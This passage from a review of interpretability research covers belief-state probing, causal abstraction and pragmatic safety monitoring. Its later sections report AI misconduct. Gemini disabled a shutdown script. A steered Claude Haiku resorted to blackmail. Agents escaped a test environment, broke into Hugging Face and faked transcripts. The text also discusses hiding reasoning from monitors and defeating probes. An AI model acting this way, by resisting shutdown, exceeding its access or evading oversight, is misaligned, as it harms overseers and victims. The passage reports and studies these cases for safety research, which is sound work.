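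Switching off 32 of these heads in Llama disrupted the grid. Switching off 32 induction heads, which look up what followed the current word earlier in the sequence, left the grid intact but cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%. The grid is therefore not enough for the model to do the task well. But mixing alone does not explain why the grid appears only late in the sequence. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) combined walks on two graphs and found that the activations represented both graphs at once, in perpendicular subspaces. Patching late layers almost fully transferred the model's preference for one graph. They conclude that the model both infers the structure and copies earlier steps.

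Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that ordinary statistics of text can also shape how models represent concepts. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this symmetry arranges the months in a circle in word-embedding models. Their predictions also match large language models. A circle of months is therefore weak evidence for a belief state. But the circle remains even without any sentences that mention two months, which they attribute to a hidden variable that shapes the statistics. Hidden variables can therefore shape concept geometry even in a model that keeps no running probabilities over them.

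### Artificial data in pretrained models

Researchers can also give a pretrained model data from a source they control. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. Activations for different means lay along one smooth curve, and activations for different standard deviations lay along another.

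The researchers then changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predictions soon centred on 700, but they became more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. An ideal observer who assumes the source never changes would average everything it has seen. After 100 numbers from the new source, it would expect

(1,000 × 300 + 100 × 700) / 1,100 ≈ 336

Llama adapts much faster than this observer, but it could still be following Bayes' rule. An observer who expects occasional changes would also give old numbers less weight, and would adapt faster still after repeated switches, as Llama did. The ground truth is incomplete even for a list of numbers, because calculating the correct belief requires knowing the probability Llama initially assigns to a change, which depends on its training data.

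The curves mainly show how the model arranges possible means and standard deviations, which is concept geometry. They reveal little about uncertainty, because the standard deviation measures how much the numbers vary, not how unsure the model is about their mean. After hundreds of numbers, a good observer is nearly certain of both the mean and the standard deviation. The wider predictions after the switch are better evidence of uncertainty, though Sarfati and colleagues have no correct belief to compare them with.

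*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original belief-state experiments by putting sequences from artificial HMMs into the prompts of pretrained models. In most cases, the models' predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe recovered the correct belief and showed a noisy version of the fractal triangle. Replacing that belief with another usually changed the prediction as expected, except in the earliest layers. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe also recovered the belief well, but replacing it did not have the expected effect on predictions.

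Dai and colleagues also compared the beliefs with simpler quantities that a model might use. Of these, a weighted summary of the last few tokens had the strongest effect on Qwen's predictions. They conclude that pretrained models approximate the best prediction from a limited window of recent tokens and do not update a belief step by step. The two methods can give similar results because old tokens often carry little information about the current state. A good fit between activations and beliefs therefore does not show which method the model uses.

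### Emotions in stories

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short, machine-written stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening and disgusting the story was so far. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole and rises when he rescues the creatures trapped there.

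The researchers also ran the model on the stories without asking it anything. Linear probes on layer 9 predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, an article about the study, gives this as a reason to trust the ratings, since the model seems to process the emotions unprompted. But probes for six arbitrarily chosen concepts did almost as well, with an error of 0.11. The probes' accuracy may only show that an activation contains enough information to answer many questions about a story.

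Emotions with similar ratings also had similar activations. The distances between the six emotions in the ratings correlated strongly with those in the activations (r = 0.92), though six emotions give only 15 distances. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. These findings support a shared concept geometry for emotions.

The case for beliefs is weaker. Bigelow and colleagues define a belief as a probability distribution over a space of concepts, but they reduce the model's answers to an average rating for each emotion. The average is 5 whether the model puts all its probability on a rating of 5 or splits it evenly between 0 and 10, and a belief state has to distinguish these cases. The ratings also can't be checked against a correct one, because the probes are trained on the model's own answers. The model's ratings of an emotion could be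 consistent even if the emotion is not a hidden state that helps predict the text.

### A test on ordinary text

| Study | Model trained on ordinary text | Text used in the test | Correct belief known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinson | Yes | Web text | No |
| Jerpelea | No | Natural-looking text with a planted variable | Yes |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Yes | Lists of numbers | Only the true mean and standard deviation |
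| Bigelow and colleagues | Yes | Machine-written stories | No |

Ordinary language models probably track some hidden properties of what they read, but none of these four studies shows that a model trained on ordinary text keeps correct probabilities over that text's hidden states. Jerpelea has the strongest evidence for the probabilities but used a model trained on specially written text. Levinson studied ordinary text in a pretrained model but could not verify the probabilities. If models keep separate beliefs about separate factors, as Shai and colleagues found on artificial data, researchers could test one variable at a time without a complete HMM for English.

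Jerpelea proposes estimating how a natural variable changes in a model's training text, then using this to predict the concept's geometry in an existing model such as OLMo. A similar experiment could test beliefs directly. OLMo's training text is public, and much of it has a known source, such as an encyclopedia, a discussion forum or a code repository. Researchers could hide these labels and train a separate predictor on each source. They could then use Bayes' rule to combine the predictors' probabilities into a belief about the source after every token. They could check these beliefs without looking inside OLMo, because about 70% of the passages given a 70% probability of coming from the encyclopedia should come from it.

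A decisive test would use passages with nearly the same next-token probabilities but different beliefs about the source. A probe on OLMo's activations should recover those beliefs, including intermediate ones, on passages it was not trained on. The researchers would then swap one belief for another, including at earlier positions so that the model could not recompute the original, and add the same new sentence. If OLMo uses a belief state, its later predictions should match the belief that Bayes' rule gives when it starts from the swapped-in belief. If the predictions change only when the most likely source changes, OLMo is using a label for the source rather than a probability distribution.

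## When is it shown that a model uses a representation, and how?

Even if a probe decoded OLMo's beliefs, the probe might have computed them itself, and the model might never use them. Swapping one belief for another addresses both doubts, but a rival explanation of the model could predict the same result.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

A powerful probe can score well without finding anything the model has learned. If an activation still identifies the current word, a probe with enough training data can memorise an answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it in every sentence, so "cat" might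 always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its real-task score is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, although the two probes are about equally accurate. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The higher accuracy on the first layer may simply be because that layer makes each word easier to recognise.

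The right control depends on what a probe could exploit. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels make the task unnatural, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but keeps one label in the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that a probe must use more than position to beat it. All 50 probes in the main analysis did.

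A probe might be able to recover belief states from a record of recent tokens, without using anything the model learned. Shuffling the beliefs, as Shai and colleagues did for Mess3, does not test for this.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) made this comparison. An exploratory version of the paper appeared in May 2026, and a later revision replaced its design and main results. Abdullah X trained small two-layer transformers on an HMM with four hidden states and six tokens. All versions of the HMM have the same state transitions, but the tokens are less clearly tied to the states in the harder versions. The first state emits its favoured token 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one.

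The benchmark has three parts. A linear probe reads the correct belief from the activations. A clustering method then sorts the activations into four groups, treats each group as a state, and compares the frequency of moves between groups with the true transition probabilities. Finally, a patch replaces one activation with the average for a chosen group, which should move the model's prediction towards the token probabilities of the matching state. All the figures below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another, with zero meaning a perfect match.

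| Test | Condition | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief read by a probe | Trained model | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.0029 |
| | Untrained model | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.0029 |
| | Last four tokens only | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Transitions between groups | Trained model | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| | Untrained model | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| | Shuffled groups | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Prediction after a patch | No patch | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
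| | Average for the right state | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| | Average for a wrong state | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

The probe explained 92.5% of the variation in the beliefs in the easy version, but it did about as well on a transformer with random weights, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens did better than both. The constrained belief update suggests that this is because a linear probe can add up the separate contributions of the recent tokens from any vector that keeps those tokens distinct.

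Other belief-state results might still pass the same test. Shai and colleagues found no fractal at the start of training. Evidence about the state also fades faster in this benchmark than in their version of Mess3. The benchmark's transition probabilities imply that even the slowest-fading evidence shrinks by about a third at each step, compared with 15% in Mess3, so a short record of tokens is a better substitute for the belief here.

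The medium version gives the clearest sign of learning, since the trained model beats the untrained one on transitions and the patches work only with the right state. The failure in the hard version may only show that the models had learned too little. Training stopped once a model's loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible (a nat is a unit of prediction loss). With the published probabilities, even an observer who knew the hidden state would gain only about 0.019 nats over one who knew only how common each token is, so a model that ignored its context could have met this criterion.

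If the code numbers layers from zero, as is usual, the patches change the activation after the last layer, which the model only has to turn into a prediction. They would then show that the grouping affects the next-token prediction, but not that any attention head or MLP uses it.

### Choosing a feature by its connections

Steering directly tests whether a model uses a representation, but researchers still need to know which of many similar directions to steer. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that circuit information can help them choose. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to "green" in similar texts and favoured green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

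The difference became clear from the later features that each one feeds into. The researchers ranked these by the strength of the connection, weighted by how often the connected features are active together. The feature that had no effect feeds mainly into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. The other feeds into features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". This suggested that the feature that had no effect on the earlier prompt should matter when the model is asked for a hexadecimal code. When the researchers asked for the hexadecimal value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

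They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. The score was the average position of the correct feature, from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
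| Those texts and the words it favours directly | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual description of a feature, a list of the texts that activate it, was barely better than guessing. Connections helped, but the correct feature still often didn't rank first. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

They also tried the method on a blackmail scenario like the one in the emotion study. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. A monitor built on one of the others could have fired on the right texts while missing the feature that drives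 the behaviour.

### Causal abstraction

If intervening on an activation changes the model's output, something in that activation affects the output. To show which algorithm the model follows, researchers also need to predict what each intervention will do. Causal abstraction formalizes this test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against plausible explanations that have nothing to do with a model's internals.

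Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One algorithm first calculates p = a + b and then adds c. Given 1, 2 and 3, it gets p = 3 and outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 7, it gets p = 9. If we run it on 1, 2 and 3 but set p to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

Suppose a researcher thinks a network adds a, b and c by first calculating p = a + b and then adding c. The researcher has to say which part of the network's activations holds p. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 7, copies that part into a run on 1, 2 and 3, and checks whether the output is 9 + 3 = 12. Another algorithm might calculate q = b + c first and then add a. Both algorithms answer 6 on 1, 2 and 3 without any intervention, but copying q would give 1 + 12 = 13. The swap can therefore distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is the interchange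 intervention accuracy. If every intervention on the algorithm has a matching intervention on the network with the same effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Prakash and colleagues tested their lookback program with swaps like these.

A variable such as p will rarely occupy its own neurons. Researchers therefore use an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to rewrite the activation in new coordinates, swap the coordinates assigned to p, and convert back:

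h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁) with the coordinates for p taken from φ(h₂))

Here h₁ comes from the run on 1, 2 and 3, and h₂ from the run on 4, 5 and 7. The usual method trains φ so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer. In most work φ is a rotation, which assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace, but causal abstraction does not require a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when φ can be any invertible function.

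They proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs it. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may lose information about the input, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also have room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the proof works because φ can compute the whole task. Each activation still identifies the input, so φ can recover the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs and write it into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that makes the network give the required answer. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of how the network normally works.

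The experiments show that training can find such maps. The first experiment used a small network that decides whether two pairs of vectors are alike by checking whether each pair matches and whether those two results agree. With rotations, this algorithm fitted well in early layers and much worse in the third. With a flexible map, it fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables had depended on the choice of map. The most flexible map reached more than 80% even on networks with random weights.

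They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on picking the indirect object, a task Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm needs one variable, which records whether the person giving something was named first or second. Flexible maps scored 100% on models with random weights. The two smallest models never learn the task, but flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with them, though less well after training than before.

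Rotations gave more sensible results. On the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only after the model was trained, roughly in step with its accuracy. This is a reason to prefer rotations, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this preference. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may learn part of the task too.

When the researchers trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases. Testing on new names is a better safeguard than testing on new sentences with the same names, and it doesn't require assuming that the model stores everything linearly.

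### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a limited map, more than one explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every candidate explanation. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ. XOR can be computed in many ways. One can check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

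The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they tested every circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that passed every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

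As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Some of these explanations would probably fail the completeness test from the indirect object study, because the network contains a spare copy of the mechanism. Both copies are real, so explanations that describe different copies need not conflict. Méloux and colleagues tested whether a circuit works alone, and suggest a stricter standard that would also require justifying what the circuit leaves out. But completeness would not determine which of hundreds of interpretations to give the neurons in a circuit, and choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

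Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. They describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps can work through "dormant pathways" that the model does not normally use. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who wants to change an answer, but not for someone who wants to know how the model reached it. Enlarging Llama's circles tenfold, for example, does not show how much the model relies on them at their normal size.

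The Clock and the Pizza are two explanations of how a network does modular addition. Both start from numbers represented as points on a circle, so finding the circle doesn't show which one a network uses. The Clock multiplies quantities from the two inputs, so the effect of nudging one input depends on the other, whereas the Pizza averages them, so nudging either input has the same effect. To tell them apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects were on a scale from −1 to 1. A network with constant attention scored 0.99, close to the 1 expected under the Pizza, while one with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

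A network that uses the Pizza algorithm should also make mistakes on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre. When the researchers reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs and was 32.8% overall. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle covers gaps left by the others. The other network's accuracy did not depend on distance in this way.

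Even these differences may not show that the networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and combining the groups leaves one candidate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues likewise concluded that the networks learn the same algorithm. If this is right, both networks combine several periodic clues, and the Clock and the Pizza are rival accounts of how each clue arises. A claim about a network's algorithm therefore has to specify its level of detail.

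### What belief-state theory fixes in advance

Belief-state theory gives researchers less of this freedom. They calculate the target before they look inside the model, so they cannot adjust the labels until something fits. They normally allow only a linear map from activations to beliefs, so the map cannot do the whole task. The theory also gives the correct probability of every continuation from every belief, so a swap can be checked against many probabilities instead of a single answer. But Markovian Circuit Tracing shows that a linear map to a fixed target can still succeed on an untrained model.

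The target also depends on the choice of HMM. Two HMMs are equivalent if they give every possible sequence of tokens the same probability. We cannot tell equivalent HMMs apart from any amount of text. For example, we can split state C of Mess3 into two states, C₁ if the last token was 2 and C₂ if it was not, and let both then behave exactly as C did. The new HMM has four states, so its beliefs lie in a tetrahedron, but it is equivalent to the original.

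Choosing the smallest HMM removes pointless splits like this one, but may not leave a single candidate. *Learning Parametric-Output HMMs with Two Aliased States* (2015) describes a class of HMMs for which infinitely many others of the same size are equivalent. The reason is a change of coordinates. With b for the belief, T(w) for the product of the matrices for the tokens in a continuation w, and **1** for a column of ones,

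P(w | past) = b · T(w) · **1**

Now take any invertible matrix R and define

b* = b · R, T*(x) = R⁻¹ · T(x) · R, **1*** = R⁻¹ · **1**

When we multiply these together, each R meets an R⁻¹ and cancels, so

b* · T*(w) · **1*** = b · T(w) · **1**

The new matrices give exactly the same predictions. If they contain no negative numbers and **1*** is still a column of ones, they describe another ordinary HMM with different hidden states. Otherwise they describe a generalised HMM. *Local Equivalence Problem in Hidden Markov Model* (2018) proves the converse, that if we ignore differences that never affect the tokens, two HMMs are equivalent only if an invertible linear map of this kind connects them.

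A linear probe cannot distinguish between these descriptions. If it recovers b, multiplying its output by R recovers b* just as exactly. Xiangchen Song describes a similar problem for SAEs in *Understanding Language Models 1*, a 2026 blog post. Rotating a set of feature directions and counter-rotating the amounts of each feature leaves the activations unchanged, so researchers need an extra assumption, such as sparsity, to prefer one set of directions.

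Every smallest description has the same number of dimensions, whatever R is. In each one, two contexts share a point exactly when they lead to the same predictions about the future. If the predictions after one context are an even mixture of those after two others, its point lies halfway between theirs. Changing R can change the distances, the angles and the corners of the simplex. The Mess3 fractal, for instance, would still consist of shrunken copies of itself but might look stretched or skewed.

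Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, show how to describe these fixed properties without choosing hidden states. They represent each context by the probabilities of a short list of continuations, and use these probabilities to convert any model of a process into the same smallest generalised HMM. For an HMM with n states, the list needs at most n entries, including the empty continuation. In Mess3, the probabilities of two of the three tokens are enough. In RRXOR, the list has to include longer continuations, because some contexts give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens.

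The exact distances in the RRXOR result depend on the chosen HMM, but the finding that the model separates contexts with different futures does not. A good fit is therefore evidence that a model represents what the past implies about the future, but not that it contains the particular states the researchers wrote down. This distinction matters little when the states are called A, B and C, but much more if someone labels one of them "the writer is lying".

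*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) showed networks learning the smallest HMM, a generalised one, and included stronger controls. Randomly initialised networks fitted that HMM's beliefs poorly. The researchers also compared the fit with that of the best ordinary HMM that remembers only three tokens. These controls address much of the doubt that Markovian Circuit Tracing raises, at least for the processes the researchers used.

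A model can arrange even the smallest description in more than one way. When several independent factors produce the tokens, the model could hold one joint representation or a separate belief about each factor. A linear map takes the joint representation to the separate beliefs, so a probe for the separate beliefs would succeed on either form. Shai and colleagues therefore had to count dimensions to tell the two forms apart.

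The theory also does not specify the mechanism unless researchers add an assumption about the parts of the model that carry out the computation, as Piotrowski and colleagues did to predict the attention weights in their one-layer model.

### Conditions for a combined explanation

An explanation of what a model represents and how it computes with that representation should begin with a claim that holds under any description of the same data, such as "The model distinguishes these contexts because their futures differ." The claim "The model believes it is in state B" also needs a reason to prefer the HMM that contains state B over others that describe the same data.

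The readout should then outperform readouts from the simplest sources of the same information: an untrained model of the same design, the recent tokens, the position in the text, or, as in Levinson's search of Gemma, clusters of features grouped at random. The split version of Mess3 provides another control, because whether the process is in C₁ or C₂ depends on the past but doesn't affect the future. If a probe recovers this distinction as well as it recovers the belief needed for prediction, the activations may only be storing recent tokens.

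Swaps need an equally strict test. Researchers should fit the map on some contexts and use it on others that differ in more than wording, such as new names or longer sequences. They should change only the quantity in question, keep the activation at a normal size, and compare the whole predicted distribution over several later tokens. They should also check that when two contexts contain different tokens but lead to the same belief, exchanging their representations of that belief leaves every prediction unchanged. Markovian Circuit Tracing includes a rough version of this test. In the easy version, exchanging activations from the same group changed the output by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.236 for different groups.

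In the explanation, researchers also have to identify which parts of the model write the quantity and which parts read it, and predict what happens when one of them fails. In the one-layer Mess3 model, for example, they could delete what the attention head copies from a single earlier token. If the head computes the constrained update, the intermediate belief should move by exactly that token's correction, and the final prediction should change by whatever amount the MLP produces from the altered belief. Researchers can calculate the change in the belief from the theory, but they can't yet calculate the change in the prediction, because the MLP's calculation is still unexplained.

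Finally, researchers should look for the closest alternative explanation and run an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, as Zhong and colleagues did with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. If no available experiment can distinguish the explanations, the evidence supports only what they have in common. A researcher who had found the circle and confirmed it with swaps, but had never tested opposite numbers, could say that the network adds using angles but could only guess whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza.

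## Does safety work need the mechanism or only the concept?

A safety team may want to know only whether a model represents that it is being tested, or whether it represents a correct answer that it doesn't output. A reliable readout of that one concept would be enough, however the model computes it. The team probably needs to understand at least part of the mechanism to learn why the model doesn't output the answer, and whether the same will happen in situations nobody has tried. Researchers disagree about how much of the mechanism is worth working out, and two of the largest interpretability teams no longer treat full reverse engineering as their main goal.

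### How short an explanation can be

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that a complete mechanistic explanation must describe a huge model in detail and also be short enough for a person to grasp, and that these demands conflict. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, they add, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller.

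A short explanation of a model has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it would leave out how the model handles unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity deals with these cases, where no simple rule works, and they are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying models the way meteorologists study the weather, without following each molecule. In practice this means representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop.

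The argument about length is convincing against any attempt to explain everything a model does at once. It is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, which can be short even if the full set would be very long. A researcher can consult one explanation without knowing the rest, as an engineer looks up a failed part in an aircraft's maintenance manual. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, since researchers have mostly traced circuits on narrow tasks with tidy prompts. But it applies to concepts too, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more than a circuit does.

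Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past failures. Saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that drove a classifier's decision, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. But of the five lines of work on their list, only the Chinchilla study traced a circuit. The others mostly tried to read what a part of the network responds to, so their failures also give people who work with concepts reason for caution.

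### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why the team no longer aims at near-complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed by progress so far, including its own, and listed several obstacles. Models may spread a feature over many layers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still reproduce activations inaccurately, with no sign that the error will go away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often take over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, which makes the result hard to interpret. And an agent's behaviour now emerges over long chains of thought and many tool calls, whereas most circuit methods explain a single token. Ten months later, Cammarata argued that most neurons are already legible. If that is correct, it would weaken the concern about features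 spread over many layers, but not the one about agents' behaviour.

The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for a future safety problem. In one such task, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to discover it. Some projects are designed around a proxy task, while others start from curiosity and use one at the end to check their findings. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model at all.

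In one of the team's own cases, reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt were enough to explain its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied.

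Their main example of a problem that did require access to a model's internals comes from Anthropic. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises Anthropic's published figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 100 scenarios designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, the model never chose the misaligned action, but in over 80% of them its output described the scenario as a possible test. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. They found some of these directions just by comparing activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario with those for the same sentence about a real one. Steering with some directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%, though most settings gave between 0 and 5%. Random directions had no such effect.

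Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough. Interpretability researchers repaired a test that had stopped working, using a vector from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better. This is a good argument for trying simple methods first. It is less clear what the repaired test measured. Even at its worst, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which had a rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Nanda and colleagues say the core difficulty is ruling out side effects of the steering. One way to do that would be to trace how the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its decision.

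The post also drew objections from people who value basic science. One commenter wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that a demand for results within ten years would have steered them away from that work. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to pursue it, but expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it. The team sees full reverse engineering as one bet among several. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports from an interview with Nanda that the most ambitious version of the programme is "probably dead".

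### Anthropic's change of priorities

Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the source of its confusion appeared in the text. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a change in its interpretability research, partly because it expects reading a model's reasoning to become less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

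Models may now do more of their thinking outside their chain of thought. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that developing monitors that read activations directly has become more urgent.

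The other main reason in the update is that models have misbehaved outside the lab. Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in its context led it to act.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows both the value and the limits of written reasoning. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Henry, the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to fake or delete these transcripts, and the investigators found small-scale faking in about 7% of those they evaluated. But OpenAI reported that its usual monitor of written reasoning, which was not running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before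 the break-in.

Anthropic's new priorities are monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise. The work is no longer organised around full decomposition, but circuit methods can still help find causes. In May 2026, members of the team used the connections between features to identify which one of several similar-looking desperation features made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail.

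Much of the newer work, like the Jacobian lens, reads out what a model represents without explaining how the model computed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

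They needed that confirmation because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post criticising the pragmatic approach, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. An investigator can treat a description as a lead and check it. An automatic monitor has less opportunity to check because it has to act on thousands of readouts.

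### Whether readouts survive a change

People who want the mechanism worry more generally that readouts may fail without warning. A probe relies on a correlation in its training examples, and it may stop working if new inputs break that correlation or further training changes how the model stores the concept. Someone who knows which parts of the model write and read the concept can at least check whether they still do.

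There are clear cases of such failures. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which the sentences that most activated one neuron seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme disappeared on another dataset. The probe for hidden emotions in Sonnet 4.5 worked on dialogues like those in its training set, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little discernible emotion. A model can also change in ways that defeat a probe. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training.

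There is equally concrete evidence on the other side. The plain probe for harmful requests to Gemma 2 still scored 0.999 on kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data. Probes built on a few SAE features, which are easier to interpret, did worse. The Chinchilla study found that circuits can also fail when the input changes.

Knowing the mechanism helps predict where failures will occur, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters could predict that "@@" might disrupt the count. With only a probe, researchers have to test many kinds of input and may miss the one that causes a failure. That may be good enough for a monitor that faces familiar kinds of input, but it is much less reassuring if the model has learned to avoid detection.

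### Why Haiku gives the wrong answer

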